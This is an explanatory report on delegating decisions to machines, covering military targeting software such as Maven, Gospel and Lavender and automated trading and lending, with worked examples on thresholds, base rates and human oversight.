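# Automated decision-making in war and the economy, and the risks of delegating decisions to machines

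## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions, or to prepare them for a person. Armed forces use it to find targets and shoot down missiles, banks to grant or refuse credit, card companies to block suspicious payments, trading firms to buy and sell shares, and welfare agencies to work out what a claimant owes. All of these uses rely on cyber systems, which are networked computers and software that take in data and produce or carry out a decision. How much a person still does varies widely between systems.

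*AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes the use in 2020 of a system that left a good deal to people. At a command post in North Carolina, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images that a program had scanned moments earlier. The program had picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted them to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher.

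A share-trading program works without any such pause. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share throughout the day, and earns the small gap between the two prices. Its program reads each price change from the exchange, recalculates what the share is worth, cancels the old offers and sends new ones, often in well under a thousandth of a second. Traders don't see an order before it reaches the exchange, and they look at it afterwards only if something goes wrong. The staff watch totals, such as the day's profit and the number of shares the firm holds.

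### The steps of a decision

A military or economic decision has six steps: collect data, analyse them, recommend an action, choose one, act, and check the result. These steps extend a model from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. This report adds the final check and splits the third class into recommending and choosing, since most disputes about automation concern who chooses.

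Their central claim was that designers can automate each function separately and to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies this to three decisions. Its military column describes the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that came out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The description comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The other two columns show common commercial arrangements.

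| Step | Air strike | Market maker's order | Consumer loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Software merges drone, satellite and other feeds | Program reads the exchange's prices | Software fetches the credit file |
| Analyse | Computer-vision models label possible targets | Program recalculates the share's value | Model estimates the chance of default |
| Recommend | Software ranks the available weapons | No separate step | Software proposes approval or refusal |
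| Choose | User selects target and weapon | Program fixes price and quantity | Program settles clear cases, a loan officer the doubtful ones |
| Act | User orders the strike | Program sends the order | Software pays out the money |
| Check | Staff watch the effects on surveillance feeds | Staff review totals | Lender learns over months whether the borrower repays |

Each step can also be automated to different degrees. In 1978 Sheridan and another engineer, William Verplank, drew up a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the person works unaided. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, at level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Critics objected that a single scale makes every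 gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Splitting the decision into functions partly answers the critics' objection. The strike in the table rates high for analysis and low for choice, a difference that one number for the whole system would hide.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to search images for tanks now checks labels that software has placed on them, which requires a different kind of attention. They therefore proposed judging any level of automation first by its effect on human performance, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

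Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, applies mainly to the middle two functions, analysis and selection. *Impacts of machine learning on work*, which applies the same four functions to information-processing jobs, treats these two together as matching an action to a set of input conditions. Software can learn to do this from past cases, as long as they resemble future ones.

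### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a shorter vocabulary, which describes three positions a person can have in relation to the machine. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined these positions for weapons, but they apply easily to commerce too.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the individual case. The soldiers who confirmed the tank were in the loop, and so is a loan officer who signs off each loan. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Examples are a crew supervising an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles and a trader with a switch that cancels all of a program's orders. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time. A card company's filter that refuses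 a payment at night usually works this way. The cardholder can telephone and have a clerk lift the block, but the clerk is not on the loop because the refusal has already taken effect.

Official terms do not match these categories exactly. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons uses "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for on-the-loop weapons and "autonomous weapon system" for out-of-the-loop weapons, but the second term also includes the first. A Pentagon official and a campaigner may therefore mean different weapons when they speak of autonomous weapons.

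A more serious difficulty is that the three labels specify a person's place in the process but not what the person can accomplish there. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons, agreed that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. Time is the usual constraint on oversight. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, but it does explain the concern about speed. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics questioned whether people could verify targets at the speed of the software (Oliverio,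 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates the action, with possible future systems in which AI initiates it under human control, according to haqqin.az's *У Пентагона новая доктрина* ("The Pentagon Has a New Doctrine"), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. That would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI does not select and strike targets autonomously and that commanders keep control of every decision.

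### Taking and refusing a machine's advice

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. An automated decision takes effect without a person approving that particular case. The boundary between the two can blur in use. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

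Such a person can err through automation bias, which is following a machine's recommendation when the available evidence shows that it is wrong, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right. A record of clicks is not enough to identify either error. If every target was genuine, the artilleryman made no error. If some were false but he could not have learned this from his screen or his files, the fault lay with whoever designed the screen, and he did not show automation bias.

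An invented example shows how the two errors trade against each other. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right. A reviewer who accepts them all lets 5 errors through. A second reviewer rejects 10, and catches 3 of the bad ones but throws out 7 good ones. She has let 2 errors through and added 7 of her own, for a total of 9. Whether she has improved matters depends on what the errors cost. For a card company that wants to keep its customers, 7 honest payments refused may well outweigh 3 frauds stopped. If the recommendations are air strikes, 3 wrongful strikes prevented may be worth far more than 7 missed targets. (Experiments have measured how often reviewers make each error, with widely varying results.)

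War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that operators defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. It also argues that they learn to distrust a model, and then work around it, if nobody has established how it fails. An army that rushes a system into service may see excessive trust give way to distrust.

### Why people delegate

People delegated decisions to machines before the present argument about AI. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began to operate SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, because jet bombers had become too fast for staff to track by hand. Its computers combined reports from many radars into tracks on a screen. Operators decided which aircraft to intercept, and the computers worked out the course. Stock markets followed in the 1980s with program trading, in which computers sent orders for whole baskets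 of shares to the exchange at once. Some funds used formulas that called for sales whenever prices fell, and many of these did so at the same time on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value.

Speed is still the reason soldiers and traders give most readily for delegating decisions to machines. A market maker that is slow to update its offers will sell to a faster competitor at an outdated price, even if that price is only a few thousandths of a second old. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, as saying in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He added that people always make the final decision to engage.

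Cooper's phrase draws on the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised in the early 1970s. Boyd held that each side in a fight observes events, orients itself by making sense of them, decides, acts, and then observes again. The side that completes the cycle faster or more effectively forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. Military writers cite the cycle to argue for automation, and it also has admirers in business, including Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. It makes a weaker case for speed than its proponents sometimes suppose, because a force that misreads the situation at the second step only takes the wrong action sooner. The historian Michael Hankins finds the model so vague that supporters and critics can each see in it what they like.

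A simpler reason to delegate is volume. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Without machines, nobody would look at much of this material, and some drone footage from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched. Card networks also handle too many payments for people to check each one.

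Delegation can also save labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. The ratio would probably shrink in a real war, but it would have to shrink a long way before the saving disappeared. Much of the saving comes from the first step of the decision, gathering the data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that his people had spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing them.

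Consistency matters most in lending and public administration. A scoring formula gives two identical applicants the same answer, which no one can guarantee of two loan officers, but it also repeats its mistakes consistently. Large language models, which are AI models trained on text that answer questions and can draft plans or operate software, offer less consistency because they can give different answers to the same question.

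### From the case to the threshold

The market maker's staff set the program's rules weeks or months in advance, without deciding on individual orders. They chose the prices it would read, its profit target and the loss at which it would stop. When a system decides individual cases automatically, people make their choices earlier, mainly about the data, the objective and the threshold, which is the score above which the system flags, approves, refuses or acts.

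The objective a model is trained on is easy to overlook. A lender can train a model to predict which applicants will miss payments or which will be profitable. A borrower who is often late but always pays in the end does badly under the first objective and may do well under the second because of the late fees. The result can differ for the same applicant and data because someone at the lender defined success differently.

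A decision threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrong decision is compared with how good a correct one is. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs $900. If *p* is the applicant's probability of default, the lender expects to gain 100(1 − *p*) and to lose 900*p*, so the loan is worth making only when *p* is below 100/(100 + 900), or 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to a strike, where the stakes are higher. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a genuine military target, *B* the value that an army attaches to a correct strike, and *C* the harm that it attaches to a wrong one. Striking has a positive expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). A threshold of 0.9 therefore treats a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a correct one is good, and a threshold of 0.99 treats it as 99 times as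 bad. An engineer who sets the threshold makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing. The system's scores are often not true probabilities, and in that case nobody knows what judgment the threshold expresses.

Thresholds shape decisions even when a person approves every case. The soldier in the loop can reject vehicles that scored above the threshold but never sees those that scored below it. Likewise, someone who reviews only refused loans doesn't see the bad loans that the software approved.

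Weapons have long acted on choices that people made in advance. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published by War on the Rocks, observes that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow envelope and against parameters that people set beforehand. People also choose a learned model's data, objective and threshold, so the article overstates the contrast when it holds that AI in targeting differs because it "reaches the verdict itself". But with a learned model, people lose the ability to foresee what the system will select. An officer who sets a gun to fire at anything above a certain speed on a certain heading can say beforehand what it will fire at, while one who sets a learned model to flag everything that scores above 0.9 has to wait and see which vehicles it flags.

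The choice also affects more people when it is made as a general rule instead of case by case. A loan officer who is stricter one afternoon affects a handful of applicants. If the lender lowers the highest risk of default it accepts from 10 percent to 8 percent, it rejects every applicant between the two figures without anyone opening their files.

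## How military targeting software turns data into recommendations

US forces use the Maven Smart System to process a target from its detection in an image through to an order to fire. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines this kind of software by six functions. It takes in data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its data with other users, and connects to existing military systems. The functions overlap in time, and a single strike can involve all of them.

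### From sensor to fire order

Ingesting data means merging feeds in many formats into one store and keeping it current. In 2024, the version of Maven used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Analysts previously had to consult several disconnected systems, and some worked from printouts. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

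Computer-vision models, trained on labelled examples to recognise objects such as tanks and launchers from above, then search the images. The software draws a yellow box on the analyst's screen around each object the model detects, but the box doesn't give the object's position on the ground. In Maven's early trials, the team paired the detector with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and shows it on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

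The software then matches the detection with other information it holds, such as intelligence reports, and compiles a file on the target, called a target folder. Much of the evidence that an object is a lawful target comes from these records, because an image can show a building with trucks outside but seldom who works there. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and a confirmed target can then be added to a list ranked by priority.

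The software next shows users different information depending on their jobs. An artillery officer at corps level sees likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to hit them, while an air defender sees aircraft that may be hostile and the means of intercepting them. Users can also redesign the workflow, for instance by running steps in parallel instead of one after another. Whoever arranges the workflow therefore also decides who examines a target and at what stage.

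To propose a weapon, the software ranks the available units or aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. The right weapon also depends on the purpose, which somebody has to decide first. A commander may want to close a building for a week, destroy it, or destroy only its contents.

The request then goes up the chain of command. Once a person approves it, Maven transfers the target information and the fire order to the artillery's own control system, so nobody has to retype them. Retyping coordinates was slow and introduced mistakes, but it also made someone read them again. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Since Maven gives many headquarters the same data, a mistake may also reach all of them.

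### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reported that about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could match the much larger targeting cell of 2003. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. She was studying how the army and its contractors had built the software, and she left out details of its use because the software was still in operation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

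The comparison is only of staff size, and Probasco does not give the share of targets that either cell missed or misidentified. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets that were not hidden among civilians. The figure of 20 also covers only the cell itself. At least 21 software and AI companies contributed to Maven, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them.

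Those soldiers did find faults. The corps' first test, in August 2020, went poorly, and one soldier said early on, "This s--- don't work." Operators later switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, and the developers improved one that performed worse after the weather changed. So experienced users can notice when a detector is failing, at least in an exercise with its developers on hand.

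Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

The comparison is also of little use for judging air strikes, which are planned in a separate 72-hour cycle. Planners must match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a qualified crew and often a tanker for refuelling, and much of the information they need is in individual squadrons' spreadsheets. In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no sign in open sources of a decision-support system that managed the whole cycle. They also point out that faster artillery will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

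### The scale of use in Iran

The numbers were much larger in the war with Iran. After the 1,000 targets of the first day, the total passed 2,000 within 96 hours, and defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb them, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. That averages about 420 a day after the fourth day. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026), citing CSIS, gives a similar rate of 300 to 500 a day for the period after the third week.

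These totals of targets struck do not show how many were found by Maven, were on lists before the war, or turned out to be what the staff believed. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Maven's main contractor, the data-analysis company Palantir, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

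Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* ("Palantir says the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's models"). That is about 14 seconds per strike, so either the software does nearly all of the planning or the figure excludes the people who check and approve the results. Sankar speaks for the vendor, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the 72-hour air cycle. In the same interview, he disputed a Bloomberg account that staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

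### The language model inside Maven

Palantir later added a large language model to Maven, though finding tanks in images does not require one. Until 2026 the model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The language model lets users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS reports that an anonymous official credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but outsiders cannot check either figure.

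Reports disagree about how close Claude came to selecting targets. Before the war, Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. That account does not separate Claude's work from the rest of the system's. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* ("The Pentagon's Problems with AI") cites BBC sources who said that Claude and other language models received data from Maven and helped identify potential targets and write one-page reports for superiors. CSIS describes a role closer to that of a research assistant, answering questions and suggesting courses of action.

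Engineers can test a detector by running it on labelled images and counting its errors, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for checking a language model's paragraph about what the enemy intends. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that tools for automatically detecting AI failures mostly do not exist yet. Their own proposals limit language models to narrow tasks, such as preparing sanitised documents for allies.

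It is also unclear when the military stopped using Claude in Maven. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that on 11 September officials were still planning to complete that move by October. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), from 29 September, says OpenAI had already replaced Anthropic. The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Claude, but MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the military had used it in operations against Iran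 as recently as the week before.

Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements. He said the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former defence official, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the delay and told the BBC that such models "are not just plug and play". The two accounts may conflict partly because different offices switched at different times.

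The evidence that xAI's model Grok helped with missile strikes on Iran is weaker. According to Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, a reprint from the Russian state broadcaster RT, the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok in a sworn declaration. The government submitted the declaration in a lawsuit over xAI's data centres, where it had a reason to stress their military value.

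### How often a flag is right

Published accuracy figures for Maven's detectors are few and old. Trajectory Magazine reported that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy about a week into its first combat trials, which began in December 2017. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that its rate could fall below 30 percent in snow. Both reports predate the version used in Iran, which by all accounts is much better. Neither gives the share of flagged objects that were misidentified.

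The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of scanned objects that really are what the system is looking for. Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 objects, of which 1,000 are military. It finds 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest. It therefore produces 900 true flags and, from the 999,000 harmless objects, 9,990 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its 10,890 flags are correct.

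An army can reduce false flags by requiring confirmation from a second source, such as intercepted radio signals. If that source has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms 90 percent of the 900 true flags and only 1 percent of the 9,990 false ones. The army can also raise the detector's threshold. The last row of the table assumes that a stricter setting finds 70 percent of military objects and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the others.

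| Rule for flagging | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Military objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Two independent sources agree | 810 | 100 | 89% | 190 |
| One detector, higher threshold | 700 | 500 | 58% | 300 |

Both remedies miss some real targets, but in this example adding a second source misses fewer and makes a larger share of the flags correct. That gain depends on the two sources making errors independently. A second camera may mistake the same farm machinery for a launcher. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false flags, 4,995 of them would remain and only 14 percent of all flags would be right. Even the 89 percent reached with an independent source falls just short of the 90 percent threshold that applies when a wrong strike is considered nine times as bad as a correct one is good.

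The same detector's flags are correct far more often where targets are common. If analysts point it at 1,000 objects around a known armoured unit and half of them are military, it produces 450 true flags and 5 false ones, so 99 percent of its flags are correct. An accuracy figure from one setting can therefore be badly misleading in another, even if the detector performs as it did in the test.

A strike can also be a mistake even when the software identifies the object correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, but the detection could not establish who was inside. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends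 died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi also found no evidence that early Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

### Delta, Gospel and Lavender

Ukraine's Delta, developed by volunteers and the defence ministry, is mainly a shared map on which soldiers see enemy positions reported by drones, satellites, sensors and other units. The ministry said in 2024 that related image-recognition software, called Avengers, was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Armoured vehicles are fairly common near a front line, and seeing one provides most of the evidence needed to identify it as a target.

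The Israeli military's Gospel software recommends buildings and other structures to attack in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas intelligence staff had once produced 50 a year. The military says that the software gives recommendations to an analyst, and that the aim is for each recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely.

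Lavender identifies people, which is harder because membership of an armed group is rarely visible in an image. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved wide use of the lists after a check of several hundred names found about 90 percent correct. They said reviewers then often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

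The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Its account of this review conflicts less with the officers' account than it seems to, because the military was stating its rules and the officers were describing what they had seen people do. The two accounts do conflict on what the software was for, and outsiders have little means of determining which is correct.

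The 10 percent error figure the officers gave is the share of marked people whom Lavender marked wrongly, which comes to about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls it a false positive rate, which would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10 percent of the people who were not militants, or more than 200,000 people in a population of about 2.3 million.

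Later reporting put more weight on the confidence level that commanders chose. In December 2024 the Washington Post described Lavender as giving each person a percentage score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group. With such a score, commanders who accept 60 percent will get a longer and less reliable list than those who require 90, from the same software and data. The check of several hundred names measured the error rate at only one setting. One of the officers had already told +972 that the number of marked people changed all the time because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, he said, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

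## How firms automate trading, lending and spending decisions

A lender that accepts a higher risk of default gets more borrowers and more bad debts, much as an army that lowers its threshold for identifying targets gets more targets and more mistakes. But the lender can put a price on each kind of mistake, and it learns within a few years who repaid. Trading firms often know by the end of the day whether their programs made money. Firms therefore have better records than armies do of what automation has improved.

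AI is common in finance, but firms report few uses in which it decides entirely alone. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of firms already used AI. The technology news site The Stack reported from the same survey that about one use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure is a poor guide to the share of decisions AI makes alone, because it gives a market-making program the same weight as a tool that summarises documents, however many orders the program sends. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reports a similar pattern in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Banks use AI widely in credit risk and fraud detection but are more cautious about core decisions in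 the front office, while firms that trade by formula adopted machine learning early.

### From a price to an order

A hypothetical fund trades shares by computer. Its program receives market data, meaning the latest trades and the prices and quantities at which others are offering to buy or sell. It uses this data to calculate a signal, a forecast of how a price will move. Today's signal for a $50 share is a rise of 0.5 percent over the next week.

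The program then decides how many shares to hold. A common method is to hold fewer shares when their price fluctuates more. Let *R* be the loss the fund will accept on an ordinary bad day, *P* the share price, and *σ* the share's typical daily movement (the standard deviation of its daily returns). The program holds *R*/(*σP*) shares. With *R* at $30,000, *P* at $50 and *σ* at 2 percent, it buys 30,000 shares for $1.5 million. If *σ* later doubles to 4 percent, the formula allows only 15,000 shares, and the program sells half the holding even though its forecast has not changed.

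Buying 30,000 shares all at once would use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how a pension fund used to handle an order of this size. It hired a broker to find someone who would sell the whole block, or it sent a floor broker to the New York Stock Exchange to quietly buy a little at a time. Now an execution program splits up the order instead. Many such programs aim to match the day's volume-weighted average price, in which larger trades count for more. If a tenth of a day's trading normally takes place in the first half-hour, the program buys about 3,000 shares then. For each piece, it can send a limit order, which sets the worst acceptable price and may have to wait, or a market order, which trades at once at the available price. US regulators found that a program that sold in proportion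 to volume, without regard to price, contributed to the crash of May 2010.

The broker's software checks an order's size and price before sending it to the exchange. (In 2012, faulty order-sending software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.) The exchange's computer then matches the order with the best-priced offer on the other side and, among offers at the same price, usually with the one that arrived first. When a confirmation comes back, the fund's program updates its record of what the fund holds.

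Small differences in price determine whether this is worth doing. Suppose the price is $50 when the fund decides to buy, but the fund pays an average of $50.03. The purchase then costs $900 more than planned, and the later sale may cost another $900. Together, these costs would take nearly a quarter of the $7,500 the fund expected to gain from the signal.

The fund uses a strategy program, which chooses what to own. Many pension funds use only an execution program, where a person picks the share and the quantity and the software picks when to trade and at what prices. A market-making program has no forecast for next week. If it accumulates too many shares, it lowers both its buying and its selling price, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers. A strategy program loses money when its forecast is wrong, and an execution program loses money when it overpays. A market maker's main risk is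 trading with someone who has more recent information.

### What computers did to the cost of trading

Algorithmic trading grew quickly after 2000, and trading became cheaper over the same years. Electronic messages for the stock of an average large company on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005. This does not establish that algorithms made trading cheaper, since firms may have used them most where trading was already cheap. Algorithms could also have made trading more expensive, because a standing offer to buy or sell gives everyone else a free option to trade at that price, and faster computers could have made it easier to exploit outdated offers.

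Hendershott and colleagues tested this using a change in the exchange's equipment. Until 2003, clerks on the floor typed in the best available prices and barely kept up. The exchange replaced this with an automatic feed, starting with 6 large companies on 29 January, adding more than 200 others over the next two months, and converting the rest on 27 May. Faster prices help a program more than a person, and message traffic in the most active shares rose by about half. Because the rollout was staggered, the researchers could compare shares that already had the new feed with shares still waiting for it, across 1,082 companies.

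For the largest fifth of companies, the effective half-spread, which is the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best offers to buy and sell, fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). On 30,000 shares at that group's average price of $45.90, the saving is about $23, compared with a typical cost of about $505. The saving is tiny for one buyer but recurs on every trade. The figure measures the effect of one improvement in equipment, not of algorithmic trading as a whole. The number of shares available at the best price also fell, though by a much smaller proportion. The test found no significant effect in smaller companies, perhaps because the exchange converted most of them on the same day, which left little to compare.

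The study also traced who gained. The effective spread has two parts:

effective spread = realised spread + price impact

Suppose a buyer pays $50.02 when the midpoint is $50.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $50.015. The buyer paid 2 cents over the midpoint, but the price has since moved 1.5 cents against the seller (the price impact), who keeps only half a cent (the realised spread). After the change, price impact fell sharply, which fits the idea that programs withdraw out-of-date offers before others can trade against them, but the realised spread rose. Investors paid less, and those who supplied the offers kept more of what investors paid. The researchers had expected competition to reduce these profits, and they suggested that few firms yet had good algorithms. The abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?*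 (2011), keeps the main result and adds that quotes became more informative about a share's value.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later studied the cost of the race for speed in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that include failed attempts to trade, which let them identify the losers of each race as well as the winners. For a typical large company, firms raced for the same out-of-date offer about once a minute, and these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 percent. This is compatible with the New York result, because trading could become cheaper when computers replaced clerks and still be more expensive than it would be if firms did not have to defend their offers against rivals a few millionths of a second faster.

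### From an application to a cut-off

An application for a $2,000 loan goes through a similar sequence. Software checks the applicant's identity, fetches her credit file, and turns it into inputs such as the number of payments she missed last year and how much of her credit limit she uses. A model trained on data about past borrowers uses these inputs to estimate *p*, the probability that she will default. The software then compares *p* with a cut-off. Many lenders also apply fixed rules, such as a minimum income, and send doubtful cases to a loan officer.

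The rule from the earlier loan example can be put in general terms. Let *G* be the lender's gain on a repaid loan and *L* its loss on a default. The expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* = *G* − *p*(*G* + *L*)

which is positive when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is $200 and *L* is $1,800, the cut-off is 200/2,000, or 10 percent. An applicant with a *p* of 8 percent brings an expected profit of $40, and one with a *p* of 12 percent an expected loss of $40. Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters, so the cut-off is the same as it was with $100 and $900.

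If the lender changes either amount, it changes who gets a loan, even with the same model and the same applicants:

| Lender's assumption | *G* | *L* | Cut-off | Applicant with *p* = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 | $1,800 | 10% | Refused |
| Counts late fees as income | $300 | $1,800 | 14.3% | Approved |
| Takes collateral | $200 | $1,000 | 16.7% | Approved |
| Adds the cost of pursuing the debt | $200 | $2,200 | 8.3% | Refused |

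Both amounts cover only the lender's gains and losses, so the formula ignores the harm a refusal does to applicants who would have repaid. In the starting case, they make up 88 of every 100 applicants with a *p* of 12 percent. A public lender could count this harm by adding it to the value of a repaid loan, which would raise the cut-off.

The lender also chooses what *p* measures and what data the model learns from. If it defines default as being 90 days late, *p* will be higher than if it counts only debts that are never paid. *L* should be lower, because many late payers eventually settle. A lender that switches to the 90-day definition but keeps the old *L* will refuse people it would profit from.

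A lender observes repayment only on loans it made, so its training data have a gap that more of the same data can't fill. If it has turned away taxi drivers for ten years, it has no record of how well they repay. It could approve some of the applicants it would normally refuse and watch the results. At a *p* of 12 percent, 500 such loans would cost an expected $20,000 and would help show whether the model is right about these applicants. The firm's real decision consists of these choices about money, definitions and data, because comparing *p* with the cut-off is arithmetic.

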